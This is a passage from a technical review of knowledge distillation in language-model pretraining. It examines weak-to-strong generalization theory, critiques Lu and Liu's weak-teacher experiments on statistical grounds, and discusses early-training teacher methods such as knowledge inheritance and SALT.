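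Convexity is also a problem, because averaging the probabilities of two softmax classifiers generally gives a distribution that no single classifier of that type can produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju addressed this by averaging $k$ output layers, which adds an error term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$. With 100 output layers and the small GPT-2 model as supervisor, larger GPT-2 models reached a lower loss than their supervisor on all four text datasets. But their gains were smaller than their disagreement with the supervisor, contrary to the inequality. The main reason seems to be the one in the third row of the table, since even students trained on correct labels had a noticeable loss.

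*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) drops both the convexity premise and the requirement that the student can represent the truth. Its result instead includes a remainder term, which can cancel the gain. This term is zero if the student's predictions equal a suitable average over all the teachers that could have produced that student. A student close to this average has learned what those teachers have in common, without the chance effects of any one teacher's training. In the paper's experiments, students trained on an average of several weak teachers reached a lower loss than students of a single weak teacher.

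Their result also holds when forward KL, the ordinary distillation loss, measures the disagreement, but the guarantee then applies to the reverse divergence between student and truth, not to the language modeling loss. In practice, the direction may matter less than the proofs suggest. Reverse cross-entropy gave higher accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy for all six pairs of models on one preference dataset, but lower accuracy for five of the six on another.

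### Students that can copy everything

If the student can represent the teacher exactly, the closest point to the teacher is the teacher itself, so the disagreement and the guaranteed gain are both zero. This is a serious limitation for language models, since a large network can presumably come very close to a smaller one after training on enough of the smaller one's predictions. An essay also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that the effect must therefore disappear for a strong enough student with unlimited weak labels, and proposes a cap on the weak model's total influence.

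Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this. When the student was far stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 points more of the gap on the language benchmarks and 5 more on the preference task, but finding that moment required the correct labels. However, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. With limited data, how easily a student can learn something evidently matters more than whether it could represent it in principle.

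Several theoretical results show how a limit on training can replace a limit on the student:

- Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyze networks whose hidden layer is random and fixed. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with a tenth of the error gives a student with a hundredth. With a badly chosen stopping time, the student may not improve on the teacher at all.
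- In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with abundant data that stops early fits every correctly labeled training example and none of the mislabeled ones.
- Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give teacher and student the same linear model and train both to convergence. The student can still win, but only within a certain range of teacher-labeled examples. Too few leave out much of the signal, and too many let in the teacher's noise.

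These limits don't remove errors that the student learns as easily as the truth. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for a class of regression problems, that brief training on weak labels doesn't converge to the truth, no matter how much data there is. If the student's earlier training was also biased, combining what it learned then with the weak labels generally doesn't help, because both are wrong on average.

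Real labels are right on average, so mixing them in reduces the error the student copies from the teacher. By the earlier formula for blended targets, a student that can fit anything and has unlimited data keeps only α² of the teacher's squared error, or a quarter at α = 0.5, though it would have none if it trained on the labels alone.

The theorems in this section compare the student with its teacher, which makes sense when correct labels are missing. In pretraining, the student should again be compared with the same model trained without a teacher. Li and Cai prove that, in an idealized setting, combining weak teachers with correct labels beats every method that uses the labels alone, provided the labels are few relative to the complexity of the target and the best combination of teachers captures most of the signal.

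## Pretraining experiments with weaker, equal and stronger teachers

Lu and Liu compared distilled students with the same model trained without a teacher, which directly tests whether a weak teacher helps a language model that starts from random weights. Their results support a small benefit on perplexity, but the evidence for a benefit on benchmarks is much weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

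### The main experiment

Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers, with 0.7, 1.7, 3.8 or 8.0 billion parameters and 10, 30, 50, 80, 100 or 300 billion training tokens. All of them use Meta's Llama 3 architecture and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. The main student has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens. Lu and Liu trained it six times with each teacher, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The baseline is the same model trained at α = 0, with the same random seed and the same documents in the same order.

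They measured in-domain perplexity on a billion held-out tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Their 11 out-of-distribution collections include news, court judgments, scientific papers, mathematics, code and questions in several languages. The 15 benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. A model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability.

All results are relative percentage changes from the baseline, averaged over the collections or tests. For example, the equal teacher's downstream gain of 1.5% corresponds to a rise in average accuracy from 40.1% to 40.6%. The table shows eight of the 24 teachers, each at its best α (in parentheses) for that kind of evaluation.

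| Teacher | Training tokens | In-domain perplexity | Out-of-distribution perplexity | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | 30B | −1.2% (0.2) | −0.5% (0.2) | +1.3% (0.2) |
| 0.7B | 50B | −0.3% (0.2) | +1.6% (0.2) | +0.7% (0.2) |
| 0.7B | 300B | +0.9% (0.2) | +4.4% (0.6) | +1.5% (0.6) |
| 1.7B | 30B | +0.5% (0.2) | +1.5% (0.2) | +1.4% (0.2) |
| 1.7B (equal) | 50B | +1.0% (0.4) | +3.5% (0.4) | +1.5% (0.2) |
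| 1.7B | 300B | +3.3% (0.6) | +7.6% (0.6) | +4.3% (0.8) |
| 8.0B | 30B | +3.2% (0.6) | +5.4% (0.5) | +4.3% (0.6) |
| 8.0B | 300B | +4.0% (0.8) | +7.2% (0.6) | +2.8% (0.8) |

(Positive numbers are improvements throughout.)

Ten of the 24 teachers had a higher in-domain perplexity than the baseline. Of these ten, five improved the student's in-domain perplexity, seven improved its out-of-distribution perplexity, and seven improved its downstream accuracy. Better teachers usually helped more, up to a point. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7B model gave a larger downstream gain than either of the bigger ones.

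Lu and Liu also varied the student. In the experiments below, teacher and student trained on the same number of tokens.

| Student | Teacher | In-domain perplexity | Out-of-distribution perplexity | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0B, 50B tokens | 0.7B | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |
| | 3.8B | −0.6% | +4.8% | +1.8% |
| | 8.0B | +0.8% | +7.1% | +3.1% |
| 1.7B, 300B tokens, α = 0.2 only | 0.7B | −0.8% | +2.4% | +0.3% |
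| | 1.7B | +0.2% | +2.8% | +1.0% |
| | 8.0B | +0.9% | +3.4% | +3.1% |
| 0.5B with the Qwen3 architecture, 10B tokens | 0.4B | −2.5% | +0.2% | +0.1% |
| | 0.5B | −0.1% | +1.6% | +0.2% |
| | 1.2B | +3.2% | +6.1% | +0.7% |

In these experiments, every smaller teacher improved out-of-distribution perplexity, but none improved in-domain perplexity. Lu and Liu count the Qwen3 runs as further evidence for weak-to-strong distillation, but the gains of 0.2% and 0.1% are too small to support that claim.

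The 300-billion-token run tests the earlier argument that teachers matter less as data grow. With an equal teacher at α = 0.2, the in-domain gain was 1.0% after 50 billion tokens and 0.2% after 300 billion. The teacher had also trained for longer in the second case, but its improvement did not offset the student's smaller need for a teacher. The out-of-distribution gain barely changed, from 3.0% to 2.8%.

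### Why weak teachers need a low weight

Without the language modeling loss (α = 1), weak teachers severely harmed the student's performance. The 0.7B teacher, trained on 10 billion tokens, made the student's in-domain perplexity 68.7% worse and its out-of-distribution perplexity 146.5% worse. The equal teacher made both about 6% worse, while the 8.0B teacher, trained on 300 billion tokens, improved them by 3.9% and 6.8%.

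Distillation from these weaker teachers harms the student about as much as near-perfect imitation would. The 0.7B teacher trained on 10 billion tokens has an in-domain perplexity of 21.2, and its student's works out to about 20.5. When the teacher is trained on 50 billion tokens, its perplexity is 14.9 and the student's is 14.8. The student has more than twice as many parameters as these teachers and would have reached 12.2 without a teacher. A student trained from scratch on only its teacher's predictions apparently learns most of the teacher's mistakes, unlike the pretrained students in weak-to-strong generalization.

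Across the 24 teachers, the best α rose with the teacher's quality. For in-domain perplexity, it was 0.2 for every 0.7B teacher, rose from 0.2 to 0.6 among the 1.7B teachers, and reached 0.8 for the well-trained larger ones. The noise argument predicts this, because its best weight, $V/(V+b^2)$, increases as the teacher's squared error $b^2$ falls relative to the token noise $V$.

The same formula makes the change in the target's error a parabola in α:

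$$\text{change in error}=-2V\alpha+(V+b^2)\,\alpha^2$$

The student's loss need not follow the same curve, but we can check this roughly with Lu and Liu's numbers. For the 0.7B teacher with 80 billion tokens, in-domain perplexity improved by 0.1% at α = 0.2 and got 15.8% worse at α = 1. If we fit a parabola to the changes in loss at these two points, with no change at α = 0, perplexity should be 1.3% worse at α = 0.4, which is what Lu and Liu measured. On this parabola, perplexity is best at α ≈ 0.11, where it would improve by about 0.2%.

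So 0.2, the lowest weight tested, is probably too high for some of the weak teachers, and a few of the losses in the table might become small gains at a lower weight. But for the weakest teacher, the 0.7B model trained on 10 billion tokens, the same calculation gives no helpful weight. The formula accounts only for noise in the observed tokens, but a student also makes systematic errors because its size and training are limited. A much weaker model probably makes the same errors to a greater degree, and then even a small weight on it does harm.

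For the larger teachers, the best α for downstream accuracy rose with training and then fell. For the 8.0B teacher, it rose from 0.4 to 1.0 and then fell to 0.8. Lu and Liu take the fall as a sign that these teachers had become too strong for the student. But with the 8.0B teacher, the best α for in-domain perplexity stayed at 0.8 from 50 billion tokens on, so the fall may just reflect the greater noise in downstream scores.

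### Why the gains are larger outside the training distribution

Lu and Liu conclude that distillation improves generalization more easily than it improves the fit to the training distribution. In their full results, much of the difference comes from three of the 11 collections: HumanEval and CodeSearchNet, which contain code, and XQuAD, which contains questions in 11 languages.

| Teacher | FineWeb-Edu | Code and XQuAD, average of 3 | Other collections, average of 8 |
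|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 100B tokens | +0.4% | +6.7% | +1.8% |
| 1.7B, 50B tokens (equal) | +1.0% | +6.3% | +2.4% |
| 1.7B, 300B tokens | +3.3% | +16.9% | +4.1% |
| 8.0B, 100B tokens | +4.2% | +20.7% | +4.5% |

With the strongest of these teachers, the student gained about as much on the other eight collections as on its own training distribution, but with the weaker teachers the two gains differed by one or two percentage points.

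The noise argument could explain this pattern. Educational web pages are mostly English prose, with little code or text in other languages, so the student has few examples of these to average over, and the teacher's probabilities help more there. In-domain perplexity depends mostly on common contexts, where 50 billion tokens of text are already enough to estimate the next-token probabilities well.

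The teacher may also have been trained on more of the rare material. The 0.7B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens is slightly worse than the baseline on FineWeb-Edu, but its perplexity on XQuAD is 8.4, compared with 12.1 for the baseline. Its student improved by 16.3% on XQuAD. This teacher is weak on average but strong on multilingual text, so part of the apparent weak-to-strong distillation is ordinary transfer from a better model.

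The 1.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens is worse than the baseline on FineWeb-Edu and all 11 other collections, yet its student is better than the baseline on all 12. The gains are small, from 0.1% to 3.3%, but this result is the clearest evidence in the experiment that a teacher can help even when it is weaker on every collection.

### Comparing two plain models

All these percentages depend on a single baseline run. If that run scored low on a test by chance, every student's gain on that test is inflated, whatever its teacher. Using the same seed for baseline and student doesn't solve the problem, because a small change early in training can send two runs along different paths. Kim and colleagues found about the same spread in final loss whether they changed the starting weights, the order of the data or both.

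The equal teacher in Lu and Liu's results was, like the baseline, trained without a teacher. It is the same size as the student and was trained on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The difference between its scores and the baseline's shows roughly how much scores can vary by chance.

With the equal teacher, the student still has lower perplexity than both plain models on all 12 collections. Its average out-of-distribution gain is 3.5% over the baseline and 3.3% over the other plain model, and its in-domain gains are 1.0% and 0.7%. The two plain models differ by 0.3% in-domain and by less than 0.2% on average out of distribution, although they differ by up to 5.5% on single collections. The out-of-distribution gain from the weaker 1.7B teacher with 30 billion tokens also remains, at about 1.3% instead of 1.5%, but its student is no longer ahead on three of the 11 out-of-distribution collections.

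The downstream accuracy results are less convincing. The second plain model averages 39.9%, compared with 40.1% for the baseline and 40.6% for the student. By Lu and Liu's measure, which averages percentage changes, the second plain model is roughly 1% worse than the baseline. Chance alone can therefore produce a difference nearly as large as the 1.5% gain they attribute to the equal teacher.

The baseline's score on Social IQa, a test of social common sense, also seems to have been low by chance. All 24 students in the main results scored higher, including those whose teachers were trained on only 10 billion tokens. The second plain model also scored higher, by 5.4%.

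Other pretraining experiments show similar amounts of noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports downstream averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three 3-billion-parameter runs that differ only in seed. That half-point range is as large as the equal teacher's effect on accuracy. The method tested in that study gained 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points over the plain run with the same seed, and a few repeated runs could show whether distillation's gains are as consistent. For laboratories without the compute to repeat runs, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise from how much scores vary over the last few checkpoints of a single run.

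### Benchmarks near chance

The choice of tests adds to the noise. On five of the 15 benchmarks, the baseline scores within 1.5 points of random guessing: MMLU (academic subjects), ANLI (whether one statement follows from another), CommonsenseQA, LogiQA and MedMCQA (medical exams). A model that guesses on a four-option test might score 24.5% in one run and 27.5% in the next, which is a 12% improvement by Lu and Liu's measure.

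This is expected from such small training runs. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. After 210 billion tokens, the models still averaged 25.9% on MMLU in its usual format, where chance is 25%. A 13-billion-parameter model improved suddenly at around 800 billion tokens. Lu and Liu's student is much smaller and was trained on only 50 billion tokens.

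HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible ending to a short passage, had by contrast the smallest variation between seeds relative to its score of all the tests in Madaan and colleagues' runs. Its standard deviation was 0.2 points around a score of 70. The next table shows Lu and Liu's downstream gains without the five near-chance tests, and on HellaSwag alone.

| Teacher | All 15 tests | Without the 5 near chance | HellaSwag |
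|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 30B tokens | +1.3% | +0.2% | −3.8% |
| 0.7B, 50B tokens | +0.7% | −1.4% | −2.3% |
| 0.7B, 300B tokens | +1.5% | +0.9% | −2.0% |
| 1.7B, 50B tokens (equal) | +1.5% | +0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.7B, 300B tokens | +4.3% | +4.0% | +2.9% |
| 8.0B, 30B tokens | +4.3% | +3.1% | +3.2% |
| 8.0B, 300B tokens | +2.8% | +3.4% | +4.9% |

Lu and Liu's most striking example is the 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens, which was smaller than the student and trained on less text but still improved the student's downstream accuracy by 1.3%. Nearly all of that gain comes from tests on which the baseline scored at chance level. The teacher worsened both kinds of perplexity and lowered the student's HellaSwag score from 51.1% to 49.2%, a drop far larger than the spread between seeds that Madaan and colleagues observed. All six 0.7B teachers lowered the student's HellaSwag score.

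The downstream gains from the 0.7B teachers also don't rise steadily with training. As training increases from 10 to 300 billion tokens, the gains are −0.5%, +1.3%, +0.7%, +0.9%, +0.7% and +1.5%. Lu and Liu write that more training always makes a teacher of the student's size or smaller more useful. This is true for both perplexities, where the 0.7B teachers improve at every step, but the downstream gains look more like noise around a small positive number.

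The near-chance tests affect the results for strong teachers too. Lu and Liu report that the downstream gain from the 8.0B teacher peaks at 30 billion tokens and then declines. Without the five tests, the gains from 30 to 300 billion tokens are 3.1%, 2.4%, 2.7%, 3.9% and 3.4%, with no overall decline. The gain in out-of-distribution perplexity also fell, from 8.9% at 100 billion tokens to 7.2% at 300 billion, but that result doesn't depend on these tests.

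### Choosing α on the test results

Lu and Liu chose the best of six weights for each teacher using the same evaluations they use to report the gains. This favors distillation, because the best of several noisy results is usually best partly by chance. The largest of six independent measurements of the same quantity exceeds the true value by about 1.3 standard deviations on average. The six students share a seed and a data order, so their errors may be correlated, which would reduce the bias. But with seed noise of about 1% in the downstream measure, selection could account for much of a 1% gain.

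Choosing the best weight is less of a concern for perplexity. Perplexity smoothly improves up to that weight and worsens after it, so the best results aren't isolated lucky runs. Lu and Liu make the same point.

They also repeated the analysis with one α per teacher for all 27 evaluations. Most results stayed close to the originals, but the 0.7B teacher with 300 billion tokens now made in-domain perplexity 0.3% worse instead of 0.9% better. Its best α is 0.2 for in-domain text and 0.6 for everything else, so no single student had all three gains in the first table. They still chose α using the test results, which biases the reported gains. Choosing α on half of the collections and benchmarks and reporting the gains on the other half would remove this bias without new training.

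### Text the student never read

Lu and Liu say the equal teacher differs from the student only in its random seed, and conclude that distillation transfers something beyond what architecture and data provide. But the seed also determined which documents each model was trained on, so their training text wasn't identical, though some of it may overlap.

A rough calculation suggests that the teacher and student trained on mostly different text. The longest runs used 300 billion tokens without repeating any, so the pool contains at least that many. If each model drew its 50 billion tokens at random, they shared at most about a sixth of their text. In that case, the student learned directly from its own 50 billion tokens and, through the teacher, from at least 40 billion more.

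That much extra text improves a model considerably. A plain 1.7B model trained on 80 billion tokens reached an in-domain perplexity of 11.5, about 5% better than the baseline, while distillation from the equal teacher gained 1.0%. The whole gain from distillation could therefore come from a small part of the information in the extra text. This also applies to the weaker teachers, since a model trained on 30 billion other tokens can be worse than the student everywhere and still contain information the student lacks.

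In *Distilled Pretraining*, Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025) ran the control missing here, in which the teacher sees no more text than the student, though their teacher was larger. They trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher on a trillion tokens, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same tokens with and without the teacher. The distilled student was still better on most standard benchmarks. Distillation can therefore help without extra text, but a teacher eight times the student's size can learn more from the same documents, which can't be expected of an equal teacher. Kim and colleagues used an equal teacher and the same text, but their student learned from text the teacher wrote, not from its probabilities.

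Lu and Liu would need to train an equal teacher on exactly the student's 50 billion tokens to settle the question for logit distillation. If the noise argument is right, the gain would be smaller, because the teacher would have learned some of the noise in the student's targets. If the gain stayed at 1.0% in-domain and 3.5% out of distribution, regularization or the combination of two networks' features would explain it much better than extra data would.

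### Which tokens improve

Lu and Liu also examined the students' predictions token by token to test whether distillation transfers knowledge or merely regularizes. They used about 500,000 tokens per model from FineWeb-Edu and two other collections, and teachers with 0.5, 1.7, 3.8 and 8.0 billion parameters, all trained on 50 billion tokens.

The tokens were sorted by the entropy of the baseline's prediction, which measures how uncertain it was. With each teacher at its best α, perplexity improved by at most about 1% on the tokens with the lowest entropy and by 4% to 12% on those with the highest. The gain was the same at the beginning of a document as after a thousand tokens, so distillation doesn't especially help when there is little context.

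They conclude from this that distillation can't be a form of regularization, because regularization such as label smoothing would help all tokens equally. They also calculated that label smoothing should help most on easy tokens.

That calculation is less informative than it seems, because Lu and Liu did not train any model with label smoothing. They assumed that its benefit at each token is proportional to $\log V - H$, where $V$ is now the vocabulary size and $H$ is the entropy of the prediction. This quantity is the KL divergence between the prediction and the uniform distribution, so it measures how far smoothing would have to move the prediction, but not whether the move would help.

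Uniform label smoothing would mostly hurt perplexity. A student that perfectly learned a target with 20% of its probability spread evenly over 128,256 tokens would give the likely tokens only 80% of their true probability. This would raise the loss by 0.22 and the perplexity by about 25%. Real teachers lowered perplexity at the same α, so Lu and Liu are right that distillation isn't uniform label smoothing, though this argument is simpler than theirs.

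Other forms of regularization remain possible. The noise in an observed token is close to zero when the next token is nearly certain, but 0.9 when ten tokens are equally likely. If distillation works by reducing noise, it should help most on uncertain tokens, as it would if the teacher supplied new knowledge. The instance-specific smoothing that Zhang and Sabuncu describe also varies with the token's difficulty. Lu and Liu found that most of the improved students were less confident than the baseline, which fits this kind of regularization but doesn't establish it.

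The pattern also depends partly on measuring improvement by perplexity, since hard tokens show no clear advantage in percentage reduction of loss. A model with well-calibrated probabilities has an average loss equal to its average entropy, so the hardest tokens, with an entropy above 8, have an average loss above 8. Lowering their perplexity by 4% to 12% reduces that loss by only about 0.04 to 0.13, or at most 1.6%. On easy tokens, where the average loss might be 1, lowering perplexity by 1% also reduces loss by about 1%.

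Goyal and colleagues explain the difference between easy and hard tokens with a bigram model, a simple language model in which the next token depends only on the current one. Suppose that $p$ different tokens can follow a given token. With a perfect teacher, a student needs only one occurrence of the given token, because the teacher provides the whole distribution over next tokens. Without a teacher, the student estimates the distribution by counting and needs on the order of $p/\epsilon^2$ occurrences to bring its error below $\epsilon$. For 100 possible continuations and an error of 0.1, that is about 10,000 occurrences. When only one continuation is possible, the teacher adds no information beyond the observed next token.

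An imperfect teacher can harm the student where the next token is certain, because it gives some probability to wrong tokens. Goyal and colleagues found this in tasks that require copying from the context. When all models had read the same trillion tokens, the distilled student was worse than the model trained without distillation at finding a fact buried in a long text and at answering from a passage that contradicts common knowledge. Dropping the teacher's probabilities and training on the observed token alone at the 15% of positions where the teacher was most certain recovered part of the lost performance on both tasks. Lu and Liu's evaluations include hardly any tests of this kind, so their averages could miss this harm.

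Multiple-choice tests could also miss a benefit of distillation. Goyal and colleagues gave models 16 attempts at each of a set of school mathematics problems. The distilled model solved 27% and the one trained without distillation solved 23%, although the two did about equally well with a single attempt. A student that has learned to spread its probability over several plausible continuations is more likely to find the right one over repeated attempts, but a multiple-choice test that records only its top answer doesn't measure this.

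### Tokens that only one model got right

To examine the cause more closely, Lu and Liu divided the tokens into four groups, based on whether the observed token was among the ten most probable for the baseline and for the teacher.

| Observed token in the top ten of | Share of tokens | Student's perplexity compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | about 68% | about the same |
| The teacher only | 2–5% | 30–40% better |
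| The baseline only | 2–4% | 55–65% worse |
| Neither | about 23% | about 10% better |

They interpret the teacher-only tokens as new information that the student absorbs, and the baseline-only tokens as the harm done by learning from an imperfect teacher. Stronger teachers have more teacher-only tokens (4.9% for the 8.0B teacher and 2.3% for the 0.5B one), which would explain why they help more. A weight below 1 would be best because it limits the harm from the baseline-only tokens.

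With these middle values, the group sizes suggest that most of the net gain comes instead from tokens on which the teacher's top guesses were also wrong. A 35% improvement in perplexity lowers the loss by 0.43, which over 3.5% of tokens lowers the average loss by 0.015. A 60% deterioration raises the loss by 0.47, which over 3% of tokens raises the average by 0.014, so the two nearly cancel. The tokens that neither model ranked highly improve by only 10% each, but there are so many of them that they lower the average by 0.024. For the 8.0B teacher, the teacher-only tokens contribute about as much as this group.

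A more serious problem is that sorting tokens by which model was right would produce similar differences without any distillation. If a model of this size has an even chance of ranking certain tokens in its top ten, depending on its random seed, then an unrelated third model would succeed on half of those where only the teacher succeeded and half of those where only the baseline succeeded. It would look much better than the baseline in the first group and much worse in the second, despite having learned nothing from the teacher. The baseline's score is unusually low in the first group and unusually high in the second because its own success or failure defined the groups.

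Language models that differ only in their random seed can make considerably different predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between such models during training. After an early phase of agreement, the models diverged. The larger ones later became more similar again, but the smaller ones never did. The models agreed least on rare tokens and on content words such as nouns and verbs, which are presumably common among the tokens that only one of two models predicts correctly.

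The experiments lack a control, a plain model trained with a new seed and measured on the same groups of tokens. If this model were also 30% better on the teacher-only tokens and 55% worse on the baseline-only ones, the student's figures would not show that distillation had any effect. Any improvement in the student beyond the control's would be evidence of transfer. Lu and Liu could run this control without training another model. They could form the groups with the 3.8B or 8.0B teacher and measure the equal teacher on them, since it is a plain 1.7B model with a different seed.

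## Using a weak teacher only early in training

The noise argument implies that the best weight for a weak teacher falls as the student sees more text. This suggests starting with a high weight and reducing it during training.

A teacher with a higher loss than its student can still give a better target than one observed token, so the student overtaking it is a reason to lower the teacher's weight, but not necessarily to drop the teacher. Researchers who used a weak teacher only early in training mostly followed a simpler and only roughly correct rule, that a small teacher helps until the student overtakes it.

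### Knowledge inheritance

In *Knowledge Inheritance for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Lin and colleagues (2021) used a 125-million-parameter teacher to train a 355-million-parameter student. Both were RoBERTa models, which fill in hidden words using the text on either side. Both were trained for 125,000 steps on the same 3.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia and books. For the student, α fell linearly from 1 at the start to 0 at step 40,000, and the rest of its training used the text alone.

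At step 40,000 the student's perplexity was 4.28, close to the teacher's 4.18, while the same model trained without a teacher was at 4.60. The plain model needed about 55,000 steps to reach 4.28, so Qin and colleagues report a saving of 27.3%, or 18.7% once running the teacher is counted. The 15,000 steps saved are only 12% of the full run. The student kept its advantage after the teacher was removed, finishing at a perplexity of 3.41, compared with 3.58 for the plain model.

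Of three schedules tested on a smaller pair of models, gradually reducing distillation worked best. A constant α of 0.5 worked well early on but ended with the highest perplexity. Abruptly switching from pure distillation to plain training after 35,000 steps made perplexity rise just afterward. Better teachers were useful for longer. For a 12-layer student, a 4-layer teacher helped for 22,000 steps and a 10-layer teacher for 65,000. Distillation also sped up training for next-token models with up to a billion parameters.

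An experiment by Qin and colleagues suggests that a teacher doesn't need to have trained on different text from its student. They split the corpus in half, trained a 74-million-parameter teacher on each half, and used each teacher to train students on the second half. The students' perplexity curves were nearly the same, even though one teacher had trained on the students' text dozens of times and the other had never trained on it. But a model this small can't memorize much of 1.7 billion tokens, and a larger teacher might do worse on text it had already trained on.

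### How weak is too weak

*A Study on Knowledge Distillation from Weak Teacher* (Lee, Hou and colleagues, 2023) used the teacher throughout pretraining, at α = 0.5. The student had 67 million parameters and also learned to fill in hidden words. The scores are averages on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after finetuning.

| Teacher's size relative to the student | Teacher's score | Student's score |
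|---|---|---|
| No teacher | – | 79.89 |
| 0.78 | 77.66 | 81.33 |
| 0.57 | 66.45 | 78.52 |
| 0.46 | 53.87 | 77.13 |

A slightly weaker teacher helped the student even though it was used throughout training, but the two much weaker teachers made the student worse. In the image experiments by Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, even a teacher that was wrong 85% of the time improved its student.

When Lee and colleagues quadrupled the weight on the distillation loss (to α = 0.8), students learned faster at first on most tasks but ended up worse. They recommended starting with a high weight and lowering it during training, but did not test this. They also found that copying the teacher's layers into the student before distillation gave worse results than random initialization.

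### SALT

Rawat and colleagues brought the idea to larger models with a method called SALT, short for "small model aided large model training":

1. Train a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher in the ordinary way for 208,000 steps, or 545 billion tokens, on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text.
2. Start a 2.8-billion-parameter student from random weights. For its first 36,000 steps, train it on the mixed loss with α = 0.667.
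3. Drop the teacher and train on the text alone for the remaining 172,000 steps.

They compared this with plain training and with reverse distillation, which keeps the teacher for all 208,000 steps. The few-shot scores below are averages over 28 tests, nearly all with one worked example in the prompt. The final column leaves out one of these tests, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

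| Model | Next-token accuracy | Loss on held-out text | Few-shot average | Average without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 1.5B | 57.70% | 1.951 | 42.56 | 43.14 |
| Plain training, 2.8B | 58.99% | 1.868 | 47.32 | 47.74 |
| Reverse distillation | 58.46% | 2.071 | 44.39 | 44.88 |
| SALT | 59.10% | 1.863 | 47.94 | 47.93 |
| SALT with data selection | 59.17% | 1.857 | 48.26 | 48.08 |

Reverse distillation does large harm on every measure, while the benefit of SALT is small and comes mostly from LAMBADA, where the score rose from 36.2 to 48.3. On the other 27 tests the average gain is 0.2 points. Loss improved by 0.005, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.008 between seeds that Kim and colleagues found with smaller models. The gains were clearer after finetuning. On school mathematics problems, for example, accuracy was 34.9% with SALT and 31.8% without.

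The reported 28% saving in training time is based on the few-shot average, on which SALT passed the plain model's final score at step 146,000. A forward pass takes about a quarter of the computation of a training step, and the teacher's forward pass takes about half as much computation as the student's, so distillation adds about an eighth to the computation of each step. Over 36,000 steps, this adds the equivalent of 4,500 ordinary steps. The total is therefore equivalent to 150,500 steps, 28% less than the plain model's 208,000.

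This figure is uncertain because scores hardly changed late in training. SALT's average rose by only 0.08 points over the last 30% of its run, so a small change in either model's score could move the crossing point by tens of thousands of steps. The calculation also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which is roughly half of what the student takes. A laboratory that had to train the teacher first would use more compute than it saved, but Rawat and colleagues point out that laboratories often already have a suitable small model.

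They also varied how long the teacher stayed:

| Steps with the teacher | Few-shot average | LAMBADA | Other 27 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.32 | 36.2 | 47.74 |
| 20,000 | 47.40 | 44.7 | 47.50 |
| 36,000 | 47.94 | 48.3 | 47.93 |
| 60,000 | 47.99 | 53.3 | 47.79 |
| 208,000 | 44.39 | 31.1 | 44.88 |

LAMBADA scores improved steadily up to 60,000 steps, while scores on the other tests stayed within about 0.4 points of one another. The teacher began to do serious harm at some point after 60,000 steps, but there are no intermediate results to show when.

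An abrupt switch scored 47.94, higher than two gradual ones (47.11 and 47.75). This seems to contradict Qin and colleagues, but they lowered the teacher's weight throughout the teacher phase, while the gradual versions here lowered it only between steps 32,000 and 36,000. The differences may also be noise. When Rawat and colleagues used a teacher trained 2.4 times as long, the average rose to 48.70, but more than 90% of that rise came from one test with 56 questions.

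### Easy and hard questions

SALT is based on the theory that networks learn easy patterns first. A student taught only early in training would therefore learn mainly the teacher's predictions for easy text, which are its best ones. To check this, Rawat and colleagues divided the questions in each of several tests into thirds by how well the teacher did on them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and on LAMBADA.

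| Test | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, step 36,000 | Plain training | 63 | 11 | 8 |
| | With the teacher | 67 | 10 | 6 |
| TriviaQA, end | Plain training | 80 | 28 | 22 |
| | Reverse distillation | 79 | 14 | 11 |
| | SALT | 81 | 27 | 23 |
| LAMBADA, step 36,000 | Plain training | 47 | 12 | 12 |
| | With the teacher | 56 | 11 | 12 |
| LAMBADA, end | Plain training | 70 | 29 | 28 |
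| | Reverse distillation | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| | SALT | 78 | 38 | 36 |

At step 36,000, the teacher had helped only on the easy questions, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, reverse distillation had halved the student's accuracy on the medium and hard questions in TriviaQA. The teacher answered none of these correctly, so the student apparently lost accuracy by imitating it.

The final LAMBADA scores fit the theory less well. SALT gained 8 or 9 points on each third of the questions, including the two thirds on which the teacher scored zero. If the teacher had passed on only its good predictions, the gain should have been largest on the easy questions. Perhaps the early phase taught the student something more general, such as using distant context, which it then applied to passages the teacher could not complete.

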